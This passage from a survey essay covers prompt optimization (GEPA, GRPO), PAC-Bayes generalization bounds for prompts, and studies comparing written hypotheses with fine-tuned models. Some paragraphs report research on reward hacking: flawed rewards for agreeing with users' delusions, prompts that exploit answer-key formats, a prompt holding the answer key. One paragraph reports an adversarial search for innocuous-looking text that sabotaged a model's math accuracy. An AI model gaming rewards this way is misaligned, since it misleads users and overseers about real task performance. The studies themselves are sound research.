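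The comparison also changes both the feedback and the part of the system being trained. GEPA revised text using written feedback and scores, while GRPO updated weights using only scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a richer critique can improve a search over either text or weights. The paper also cites work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search gave competitive results and GRPO did better on some tasks.

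*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) comes closest to a rebuttal. It compares GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model of the same family, using three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, such as rewarding the model for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. GEPA tended to score lower, and on two of the three tasks none of its prompts fully matched reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. Part of GEPA's shortfall came from the optimizer models, which seemed to avoid recommending that a flawed reward be exploited until the researchers explicitly asked them to. Showing the optimizer some answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning also helped, which suggests that good prompts existed and GEPA had failed to find them.

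GEPA's lead over other prompt optimizers also varies. Agrawal and colleagues found that it raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 12.2 points, compared with 5.6 for MIPROv2, an earlier method that also adds worked examples to the prompt. *PrefPO* (2026) compared both with a third method on nine tasks. The third method led on four, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two, but the third method's average of 0.875 was hardly above GEPA's 0.870.

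Together, these studies support the claim that prompt optimization needs far fewer runs, but not a general claim that it reaches higher scores. Some researchers now combine prompt optimization with weight training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a training loop in which GEPA revises the prompts while GRPO updates the weights.

### When a prompt counts as a hypothesis

When the weights are frozen, the training examples can affect a prediction only through the prompt. But an optimized prompt may contain little information about the examples. The optimized prompt that *UPA* (2026) gives for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, contains instructions to work in logical steps, consider alternative methods and double-check calculations. Someone who had never seen the questions could have written these instructions. The prompt may raise the score, but the knowledge needed to answer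 a chemistry question is still in the weights.

Other prompts contain a lot of information from the training tasks, but in a form that is of little use on other tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that carries out tasks on the command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one round of training and to 195 after a second, and the added text consisted of lessons named after particular tasks. The first round raised the agent's success rate on the training tasks from 62.5 to 70.8 percent, but lowered it from 56.8 to 54.5 percent on a larger set that also included new tasks.

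Wang and colleagues, who work for a company with a competing method, describe this as overfitting. The scores are weak evidence for that, because they come from 22 tasks with two attempts each, and the whole difference is one attempt out of 44. If the agent kept its gains on the old tasks, it succeeded on about three fewer attempts at the new ones. The contents of the prompt are better evidence. *Vestrum* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the researchers discarded a GEPA run because the prompt contained the answer key.

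A prompt that lists answers works like a lookup table. A short prompt has little room for such a list, which is one reason researchers can prove limits on its error.

A text must meet two conditions to count as a learned hypothesis. It must apply to inputs outside the training set, which a list of answers does not. It must also depend on the pattern in the examples, so that a different pattern would have led to a different text. Advice to double-check fails the second condition. The equation y = 3.29x + 3.69 and GEPA's instructions for the second document search meet both.

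A text can meet both conditions without describing what its designers hoped the system would learn. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer, to write exact values instead of decimals, and to follow the answer key's format for multiple-choice questions. Answers that had nearly matched the key now matched it exactly. The prompt describes a real pattern that holds for new problems, but the pattern concerns the answer key rather than mathematics. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, half of the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint, so a prompt that recommends following hints is a correct hypothesis about that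 reward.

Many prompts combine all these kinds of text. Xiao and colleagues trained a prompt on versions of one arithmetic word problem with different numbers, raising a small Llama model's accuracy from about 80 to 98 percent. The first revision described how to solve the problem, and that description is a hypothesis. Later revisions mostly added advice about checking the calculations. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts roughly doubled in length during training as they gained subject-specific methods, such as a standard test for whether a polynomial can be factored. The model presumably already knew the test and learned from the examples when to use it.

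*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) sorted the contents of optimized prompts into chess advice, examples, formatting rules and roles for the model to play. The prompt that produced the largest improvement was about 78 percent examples and 22 percent chess advice. Examples reintroduce in-context learning, since the model may use them in ways that no sentence describes. Only part of what the system learned is therefore a readable hypothesis, even though a person can read the whole prompt.

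Testing a prompt on another model gives some indication of what the prompt contains. A statement of a pattern should help any model that can follow it, while a phrase that happens to suit one model may not help others. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, and its average score rose by 9 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which covers several other optimizers, found that their prompts often failed to carry over to other models or other tests.

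A more direct check is to delete parts of the prompt and measure the effect. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model divide optimized prompts into segments and propose sets of segments to remove, then tested the shorter versions. They could often remove much of a prompt without lowering the reward, and sometimes the reward rose. Someone reading the full prompt would therefore have thought the system had learned many things that didn't help.

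Someone who only reads a prompt can also mistake a harmful one for a harmless one. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions and added a few pieces of trivia, including that honey never spoils. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. Methods that search over individual tokens can find effective prompts that have no readable meaning.

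## Why a short, probable sentence is hard to overfit

A short prompt has little room for a list of training answers, so researchers can prove an upper limit, called a generalization bound, on its error on new data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a short proof that covers sentences, programs and networks.

### From one rule to every possible string

Suppose someone writes down a rule before looking at any data, then tries it on n examples drawn independently from the same source as the cases it will meet later. Its training error, the share of these examples it gets wrong, behaves like the share of heads in n coin tosses and is unlikely to be far from its true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, makes this precise. The chance that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most

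exp(−2nt²)

With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most 0.7 percent.

A learner doesn't fix its rule in advance, though. It compares many rules and keeps one that fits, so it may well keep a bad rule that got lucky. To allow for this, we add up the chances. If there are M possible rules, the chance that any of them has a gap of t or more is at most M × exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives

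t = √[ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

If the rules are strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, then there are M = V^L rules, and ln M is L × ln V. The resulting uniform bound holds for all the strings at once, so it doesn't matter how the learner searched or how many strings it tried.

There are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 108. With 1,000 training examples, there is at least a 95% chance (δ = 0.05) that every string's true error is at most 23.6 percentage points above its training error.

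Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a similar bound for all prompts up to a given length, and show that the number of examples has to grow with that length. They construct an artificial language model and a data source for which long prompts fit the sample but fail almost everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 50,000, 40 tokens of prompt for every 100 examples are enough to produce a 90-point gap between performance on the sample and performance on other data.

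### A language model as the prior

The uniform bound treats "reverse the list" like any other string of the same length, including random tokens. But the proof doesn't require equal treatment. We can give each string h its own share of the failure probability, P(h) × δ, as long as the values of P(h) add up to no more than 1. Solving for t separately for each string gives

t(h) = √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

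The total chance of failure is still at most δ, and strings with a high P(h) now have a smaller gap. P is a prior, as in the Bayesian systems, and a language model can supply it because it assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. A string's negative log-probability, −ln P(h), is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. It is measured in nats, and each extra nat divides the probability by e.

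Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use a related result from 1999, the PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). In its general form, it covers a learner that picks a hypothesis at random from a distribution Q, and the cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. If Q puts all its weight on a single prompt, this divergence is just −ln P(h), and the bound becomes

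R(h) ≤ r(h) + √[ (−ln P(h) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ]

- R(h) is the true error, the share of new cases that the interpreter gets wrong when it uses prompt h.
- r(h) is the training error.
- n is the number of training examples.
- P(h) is the probability that the language model assigns to the text of the prompt.
- δ is the chance of drawing a training sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05.

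Suppose a rule has a negative log probability of 30 nats, as a ten-token sentence would if each token had a probability of about 5 percent, and it gets 5 percent of 1,000 training examples wrong. For 95 percent confidence, ln(n/δ) is ln(20,000), or 9.9, so the numerator is 30 + 9.9 + 2 = 41.9. Dividing by 1,999 gives 0.021, whose square root is 0.145. Adding the 5 percent training error gives a true error of at most 19.5 percent. Wilson's version, which omits a few small terms, gives 17.8 percent.

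The table changes the cost and the number of examples but keeps the training error at 5 percent.

| Cost of the hypothesis | Training examples | Upper limit on the true error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 nats | 10,000 | 9.7% |
| 30 nats | 1,000 | 19.5% |
| 108 nats (ten arbitrary tokens) | 1,000 | 29.5% |
| 30 nats | 20 | 104% |
| 1 million nats | 1,000 | over 2,000% |

Statisticians call an error bound above 100 percent vacuous, because every rule satisfies it. A network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits without compression, takes 11 million nats to describe. Even if compression reduced that to 1 million nats, a learner would need about 24 million examples to get the same guarantee that 1,000 examples give for the 30-nat sentence.

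A rule that makes no training errors has a much better guarantee. A rule with true error ε has probability at most exp(−nε) of getting n examples right, so the limit on true error shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. For a rule of 30 nats and 1,000 examples, the limit is 3.3 percent. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) applies a bound of this kind to short computer programs.

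The prior doesn't have to be true. As Wilson points out, a prior that favours the wrong hypotheses only loosens the bound. But the prior can't depend on the training examples. Otherwise a learner could choose its prompt first, then choose a prior that gives that prompt a probability of 1.

### Tight bounds for image classifiers

Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into vectors. To build a classifier, they wrote or learned a text prompt for each class. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose prompt vector is most similar to the image's vector. Their search builds each prompt one token at a time, adding the token that most reduces the training error. The prior came from LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The table shows their results with the larger of two CLIP models, at 99 percent confidence.

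| Image set | Training error | Test error | Uniform bound | Bound with the language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), handwritten prompts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

For ImageNet, the limit of 31.9 percent is only about 6 points above the measured error. The best earlier bound in the paper's comparison, which applied to a network's weights, was 93 percent, or 41 percent with a prior that used some of the data. By the formula, the thousand ImageNet prompts together have a description length of roughly 15,000 nats, which is small enough to give a useful limit because the training set has about 1.3 million images. The ImageNet prompts came from earlier work by other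 researchers, so only the other three rows test the search.

The researchers also replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Large networks can memorize random labels, reaching a low training error that doesn't carry over to new images. The prompts were too short to do this, so their training and test accuracy fell together as the share of random labels rose. The ten prompts had five tokens each and could hold roughly 780 bits in total. A random choice among ten labels takes 3.3 bits, so the prompts had room for about 235 of the 50,000 labels.

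The bound also helped in choosing between prompts, since prompts with smaller bounds usually had lower test errors. Penalizing improbable tokens during the search produced CIFAR-10 prompts with tighter bounds and about the same accuracy.

### When there are only a few hundred examples

People often tune prompts on far fewer examples. Akinwande and colleagues used 20 images per class to compare the prompts found by search with a linear probe, a classifier that trains a set of weights for each class on CLIP's image vectors.

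| Image set | Classifier | Training error | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Prompts | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probe | 0% | 3.8% | 259.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Prompts | 15.6% | 36.7% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Linear probe | 0% | 19.8% | 371.5% |

The probe's bound is useless, but its test error is much lower than the prompts'. Akinwande and colleagues describe the probe as slightly more accurate, but on CIFAR-10 the prompts made more than three times as many errors. A bound limits how bad a classifier can be, and choosing between these two by their bounds would have meant picking the worse one. The prompts also overfit, with a gap of almost 12 points between training and test error on CIFAR-10, so being hard to overfit is a matter of degree.

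A better prior can help when data are scarce. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash decide whether online comments were hate speech, using about 150 to 300 examples. They computed each prompt's probability after an introductory text. One described the task as finding classification labels for hate speech detection, which makes a prompt on that subject more probable. An automatic optimizer searched for prompts with a low bound or, in one run, high accuracy. The published bounds below hold at 90 percent confidence.

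| Prompt | Introductory text | Cost in nats | Training error | Test error | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" (handwritten) | none | 39.6 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 1.977 |
| The same | task description | 26.9 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 1.497 |
| A long definition of hate speech (optimized for accuracy) | task description | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.630 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" (optimized for the bound) | none | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.882 |
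| "Is this hate speech?" (optimized for the bound) | task description | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |

The long definition, which lists race, religion and other characteristics and requires an intent to cause harm, had the lowest training error and overfit the most. "Is this hate speech?" had a higher training error but a lower test error. This fits the theory, but the 95 percent confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shorter prompt is better. Even the best bound, 0.468, is about four times the measured error of 0.112, and Madras and colleagues say it isn't low enough to be useful. The comparison between bounds is also uneven, because the optimizer tested its more accurate prompts on more examples.

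Someone who only wants a guarantee can often get a better one by holding some examples back. If the 1,000 examples in the earlier calculation had played no part in choosing the rule, Hoeffding's inequality would limit its error to 8.9 percent instead of 19.5. But the learner can't use held-out examples, which matters most when there are few. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, tested whether PAC-Bayes bounds give better guarantees in that situation. On artificial classification tasks with 30 to 60 examples, they tuned both the learners and the bounds to give the best possible guarantees. The tightest held-out bound was still tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds. For text, then, the theory is more useful for explaining why heavily tuned prompts can still work on new data than for providing guarantees.

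Singhal and colleagues split 200 examples in half to get a good guarantee on a program's error. A language model reads 100 examples and writes up to five Python programs, and the system keeps the program that makes the fewest errors on the other 100. Because the programs don't depend on the second set, the penalty for choosing among five is only ln 5, or 1.6 nats, however long the programs are. If the chosen program makes no errors on that set, its true error is at most 4.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With GPT-5-Thinking and tools for running code, the method reached 100 percent test accuracy on ten of 13 tasks with inputs 100 characters long.

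One of these tasks was to determine whether ten hidden positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. A network with 75 million weights, trained on 100,000 examples, got every training example right but only 51 percent of new ones. A short program can do this task, and the program-length bound guarantees accuracy above 99 percent for a learner that finds a program this short that fits all those examples. The network's training didn't search through programs, so the guarantee didn't apply to it. Trying every program in order of length would eventually find one that works, but there are about 10²¹ strings of only ten characters. The bound limits how many examples a learner needs but doesn't specify how to find the program.

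Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap between validation and test scores for prompts that GEPA optimized. Earlier research had suggested that worked examples generalize better than instructions, but GEPA's instructions generalized well too. Agrawal and colleagues think this may be because newer models follow instructions more reliably.

### Cheap hypotheses that nobody can read

The proof holds even if the string makes no sense to a person. Akinwande and colleagues' search mostly found incoherent strings. When they restricted the search to English dictionary words, the prompt for frogs became "froggery phthalid auhuhu rippit hideousness". The ten prompts found this way had a test error of only 3.3 percent on CIFAR-10. The uniform bound also applies to incoherent prompts, and with 50,000 training images even that bound is fairly tight. Penalizing strings to which LLaMA-7B assigned low probability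 did little to make the prompts more coherent.

A few numbers can also take as little information to specify as a sentence. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers, which fixed random matrices convert into changes throughout a language model with 7 billion weights. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 144 nats, about as much as 13 arbitrary tokens, but nobody could tell from them what the model had learned.

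Wilson notes that researchers have also obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights by using the size of the compressed file instead of the raw weights. The millions of nats in the earlier calculation therefore depend on how the network is stored. Readable text can also take too many nats. A clear 50-page manual would need thousands, and a few hundred examples would not give it a useful bound. Short, ordinary sentences are a convenient way to keep the number low because language models already assign them fairly high probabilities.

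### Conditions on the interpreter and the data

The bound takes the interpreter as given and counts only the nats needed to encode the prompt. This is valid if the interpreter was fixed without access to the training examples. If it had instead memorized all their labels, the prompt "give the labels you remember" would take few nats to encode and make no training errors. It would fail on new cases, but the bound on its error would still be low.

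Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may violate this condition, because OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training data. They cite tests in the original CLIP paper in which overlap with the evaluation images had little effect. Those tests make contamination a less likely explanation for the good test results, but the proof still depends on the condition being met. Morris and colleagues have a similar problem, since the original training data of the model they adjusted may have included questions like those in the test.

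*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) shows how strict the condition is. It examines how far image networks might have overfitted the ImageNet test images after years of use by thousands of research teams. It measures a network's complexity by the length of the description an expert would need to reproduce it. The expert is imagined to have fallen asleep when the test set was created, and knows nothing discovered since. The instruction "Use Batch Normalization" is therefore not enough, because researchers invented that training technique later and may have adopted it partly because it did well on ImageNet. The description has to explain the technique, which makes it longer.

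Arora and Zhang estimated that ResNet-152, a network with tens of millions of weights, could be described in 729 bits, counting one bit for each character of English. This gave an upper bound of 8.5 percent on its true error, compared with a measured error of 4.5 percent, where an error means that the right label was not among the network's top five. A modern language model used as an interpreter is much less isolated than their sleeping expert, since it has usually been trained on a large part of the web, including many public test sets.

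These bounds also apply only to new cases from the same distribution as the training examples. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that an optimized prompt can keep doing well on held-out examples from the original source while doing worse on harder or related tasks.

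## Readable and opaque learners compared on the same data

A generalization bound limits how badly a hypothesis written as a short sentence can do on new cases, but it doesn't show whether a network trained on the same examples would do better. Finding out requires comparing the two directly, and most published comparisons change several things besides the form of the hypothesis.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

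Both learners should start from the same pretrained model, receive the same training examples, use similar amounts of computation and be tested on the same cases. Researchers often don't use the same pretrained model for both. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" works well because the interpreter learned what hate speech is before it saw any labelled comments, while a small classifier with less prior knowledge has to learn this from a few hundred labels. If the prompt is more accurate, the reason may be the interpreter's pretraining. Comparing the prompt with a fine-tuned copy of the interpreter would be a cleaner test. The CLIP experiments came close to this, because the prompts and the linear probe used the same model and the same images. The probe made fewer errors.

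Computation is harder to equalize because the methods use it at different times. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once, during training. In-context learning takes more at every prediction, since the model has to process the examples again. A rule search uses much of its computation to propose and test candidate rules, and usually does better the longer it runs.

The result also depends on which opaque learner the natural-language rule is compared with. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) taught 18 open-weight models artificial languages, whose strings of symbols follow a known grammar, from up to 1,024 sample strings. It measured how well each model's probabilities separated new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on the language in the training data. On other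 languages the two did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the training language. In-context learning performance also varied much more from model to model and changed with the choice of symbols. A rule that beats in-context learning might therefore still lose to fine-tuning.

### What the interpreter already knew

Researchers can measure how much prior knowledge contributes by removing the training examples. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* did this for five tasks: detecting false statements about images, unhealthy comments, funny Reddit posts, truthful hotel reviews and pneumonia in X-rays. GPT-4o wrote five hypotheses for each task, either from a task description alone or from the description and 30 labelled examples. Hypotheses written without the examples classified new cases with an average accuracy of 62.1 percent,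 compared with 62.7 percent for those written with them. For pneumonia, the examples made the average hypothesis slightly worse. Flipping the labels on the examples did little to change the model's dependence on prior knowledge.

Labels were more useful for selecting hypotheses than for writing them. In another version, GPT-4o still saw no examples, but it wrote new hypotheses after seeing its earlier ones ranked by accuracy on labelled validation cases. This raised the average from 62.1 to 66.8 percent. Adding the examples brought no further improvement (66.7 percent). The gain in the 2017 string-editing experiments also came from testing many sentences.

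When a system that writes its hypotheses in natural language beats a classifier, those hypotheses may be true and useful, but the training examples may have contributed little to them. The comparison should therefore include a version of the system that writes its hypotheses without seeing the training examples.

### Written hypotheses against trained classifiers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, compared written hypotheses with fine-tuned networks on prediction problems from social science. Their system, HypoGeniC, keeps a bank of up to 20 sentences about a dataset, such as "Tweets that include a link are less likely to be retweeted". It works through the training examples one at a time, and a language model labels each example using the sentences that currently have the highest rewards. The reward of sentence i is

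rᵢ = (share of its predictions that were correct) + α √( ln t / nᵢ )

Here nᵢ is the number of examples on which the system has tried the sentence, t is the number of examples processed so far, and α sets the weight of the second term, which favours sentences with few trials. Suppose α is 0.5 and the system has processed 100 examples. A sentence that was right on 6 of 9 examples has a reward of 0.67 + 0.36, or about 1.02, while one that was right on 45 of 64 has a reward of 0.70 + 0.13, or about 0.84. The system therefore tries the less tested sentence first. If too many sentences get an example wrong, the example goes into a separate pool. Once the pool contains ten examples, the language model writes new sentences about them, and the bank keeps the sentences with the highest rewards.

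Zhou and colleagues used one artificial task, in which customers buy shoes that match their shirts, and three real ones. The real tasks were to identify fake hotel reviews, pick the headline that more readers clicked, and pick the tweet that more people shared. Each test set had 300 cases, and guessing would score about 50 percent on the real tasks. RoBERTa is a small language model from 2019, and Llama-2-7B is a larger one from 2023.

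| System | Shoes | Fake reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 200 examples | 100% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 200 examples | 100% | 88.7% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 100% | 91.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 100% | 92.3% | 60.0% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with three examples in its prompt | 49.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
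| GPT-3.5 with HypoGeniC, up to 200 examples | 100% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude 2.1 with HypoGeniC, up to 200 examples | 100% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 62.0% |

With 200 examples, the fine-tuned networks learned nothing useful about headlines or tweets, while the written hypotheses scored above 60 percent. But GPT-3.5 did about as well on both tasks with three examples and no hypotheses, so much of this advantage probably came from the larger models' earlier training. With 1,000 examples, RoBERTa caught up to within the margin of error, about 5.5 points on a test of this size. On fake reviews, both networks scored far higher than the hypotheses, even with 200 examples.

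The table also favors HypoGeniC because it reports the method's best scores over all settings, numbers of training examples and ways of applying the hypotheses. When Claude 2.1 used all 200 examples and then applied only the most accurate sentence, it scored 67.3 percent on the reviews instead of 75.3. The most effective way of applying the hypotheses to reviews also gave the interpreter training examples on which each sentence had worked. Those examples could influence the predictions directly, so the higher score probably doesn't measure the sentences alone.

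Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often at least one sentence in the bank gave the right answer. On the real tasks the figure was 84 to 89 percent, which they take as a sign of high-quality hypotheses. This is weak evidence, because at least one of three independent coin flips would be right 87.5 percent of the time.

They then tested the review classifiers on hotel reviews from other websites, covering four cities. RoBERTa fell 11 points to 73.0 percent and Llama-2-7B fell 10 points to 78.7. HypoGeniC with Claude 2.1 rose by almost 5 points to 74.7. The paper emphasizes that the hypotheses overtook RoBERTa, but Llama-2-7B remained ahead of them.

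### HypoBench and distribution shift

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison by several of the same researchers, found a similar pattern. It covers seven real classification tasks, including the three above, each with a shifted test set from a different source or subject area. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each task and compared it with hypotheses that four larger models wrote and applied. The table gives average accuracy on the shifted sets.

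| Method | GPT-4o mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples and no hypotheses | 61.8% | 60.1% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| A few examples in the prompt | 65.7% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 66.9% |
| Hypotheses written without data | 62.4% | 63.4% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| HypoGeniC | 71.2% | 77.8% | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| HypoGeniC with findings from research papers | 75.3% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 74.9% |

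The fine-tuned model scored 77.3 percent on the same sets. Only Qwen's hypotheses scored higher, by at most 0.7 points, which is less than the standard errors of 2 to 4 points. On test cases from the original sources, the fine-tuned model scored 84.7 percent, 8.7 points above the best hypotheses, so its lead disappeared under distribution shift.

The two sides were unequal. Most of the interpreters were about nine times the size of the fine-tuned model, and some had help from published research, but the fine-tuned model learned from many more examples. The column for Llama-3.1-70B is a closer comparison because the same model made all the predictions. In that column, HypoGeniC did no better than prompting with a few examples.

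Unlike the five-task study with GPT-4o, *HypoBench* found that data helped considerably. HypoGeniC's hypotheses beat those written without data by 7 to 14 points. HypoGeniC uses labels to select its hypotheses as well as to write them, which partly reconciles the two results. When models read the examples and wrote hypotheses in one step, the gain over using no data ranged from 11 points for Qwen to slightly below zero for DeepSeek.

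A high score on real data can't show that the hypotheses are true, because nobody knows all the reasons people share a tweet. So Liu, Huang and colleagues also generated artificial datasets from known rules. They scored each set of hypotheses by multiplying the proportion of true features it mentioned by the average correctness of what it said about them. If a system finds three of four features and its statements about them average 0.8, its score is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 percent, even if it also produces extra hypotheses that are wrong.

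With one relevant feature and clean data, the best model scored 93.8 percent. The models handled combinations of two features well, but with combinations of three or four the best score fell to 38.8 percent. Irrelevant features and random label errors lowered scores to similar levels. The rules that generated these datasets could all be described exactly, so the failures came from the search rather than from any limit of language.

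### Writing a program or predicting the answer

The most controlled comparison of the two approaches uses ARC. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same artificial puzzles. The induction model reads a puzzle's examples and writes rules as Python programs rather than sentences, and the system runs a program that reproduces every example to produce the output grid. The transduction model reads the same examples and predicts the grid directly.

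The team wrote programs by hand for 100 ARC training puzzles. Each came with an English description and a function that generates new input grids. Language models then recombined the descriptions and wrote code for them, which produced 100,000 puzzles for the first comparison and 400,000 for the largest. The table gives the share of 400 separate ARC puzzles solved within two attempts. The combined system uses the direct predictor only when no program fits the examples.

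| Setting | Writes programs | Predicts the grid | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 training puzzles; 2,048 programs per test puzzle | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| Largest training set; 20,000 programs per test puzzle; improved direct prediction | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Reduced computation; fewer than 400 programs per test puzzle | 14.0% | 32.3% | 36.5% |

In the first row, the two copies had similar success rates but solved mostly different puzzles. Since the combined system solved 26.5 percent of the puzzles, at most about 7.5 percent can have been solved by both copies. Chance differences between two training runs could have caused this, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind from different random starting points. Copies that wrote programs tended to solve the same puzzles, as did copies that predicted grids, but the puzzles solved differed between the two groups.

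On a separate set of puzzles that each test one idea, programs did best at counting. Direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Programs also had an advantage when a puzzle combined several ideas. In theory, either kind of network could learn any of these functions, so the two should converge on the same answers with unlimited training data. The difference in their results therefore reflects which functions each learns more easily from limited data.

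Competition results at the time were consistent with this. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using only one of the approaches each scored about 40 percent, and that all the top scores came from combinations. The models in Li and colleagues' experiment had 8 billion parameters, so the split may be narrower in the far stronger systems of 2026.

### Good predictions without a statable rule

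A single model can also predict well but describe a task badly, or the reverse. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) gave four language models tasks in three forms: a few solved examples, a correct description of the task, or the examples with a request to describe the task before answering.

In one task, the model was given five input and output pairs from a straight line y = ax + b, where a and b were whole numbers. Two pairs are enough to find the line. For example, if −10 gives −213 and 9 gives 167, the slope is 380/19, or 20, and b is −13. GPT-4 Turbo predicted a new output correctly in 30 percent of cases from the examples alone and in 96 percent when it was also given the true equation. Accuracy also improved greatly with equations that the models had inferred themselves. The equation helped because the model could use it to calculate the answer.

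But GPT-3.5's success at stating the line was almost unrelated to its success at predicting from the examples. The correlation was 0.001, where 1 would mean that the model succeeded at both on exactly the same problems. The relation was similarly weak for an invented language, in which "lug" means blue and "bluf" means to repeat something. GPT-4 Turbo translated that language better with its own rules than with the correct grammar, even though some of its rules were wrong.

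The third task was translation between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The models inferred most of the vocabulary incorrectly, and their grammar sketches got only four or five of 18 features right. These written rules usually did not improve translation. A correct word list and grammar sketch did not reliably help either, so better rules alone might not have been enough for the models that applied them.

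In the 2026 study *Beyond Prediction*, models labelled items more accurately than their stated concepts did. When Liu and colleagues told the models which attributes mattered and which values counted, the models stated the whole concept correctly in 81 to 100 percent of cases where the concept joined its conditions with "and" or "or". The models also applied a correct concept much more accurately than the ones they had inferred. Their main weakness was separating the relevant attributes from the irrelevant ones. Asking them to reason step by step, or to revise their first answer, did not reliably fix this.

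Training can also produce the opposite failure. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model only to state concepts, it stated 96 percent of new ones correctly, but the accuracy of its direct labels fell to chance. Training on the two tasks together preserved both abilities. So for concepts with a compact description, neither form of hypothesis has a built-in advantage in accuracy, and how well these models do each task depends largely on whether they were trained on it.

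Research on other tasks supports the same conclusion. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models consistently did worse at continuing a pattern from examples when they reasoned in writing before answering. The paper's explanation is that models often infer the wrong pattern in their written reasoning, and that their correct answers depend mostly on pattern recognition they never put into words. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that asking a model for an explicit rule improved its answers about images, but that training the model to find rules helped far more.

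In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that could state the hidden rules also tended to play more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. The models may sometimes have succeeded by looking up similar cases they had seen, which would weaken the correlation.

These experiments mostly compare a direct answer with one rule or a handful, whereas a full rule search would test many rules and select among them. The experiments therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of learning in words.

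### Patterns that resist description

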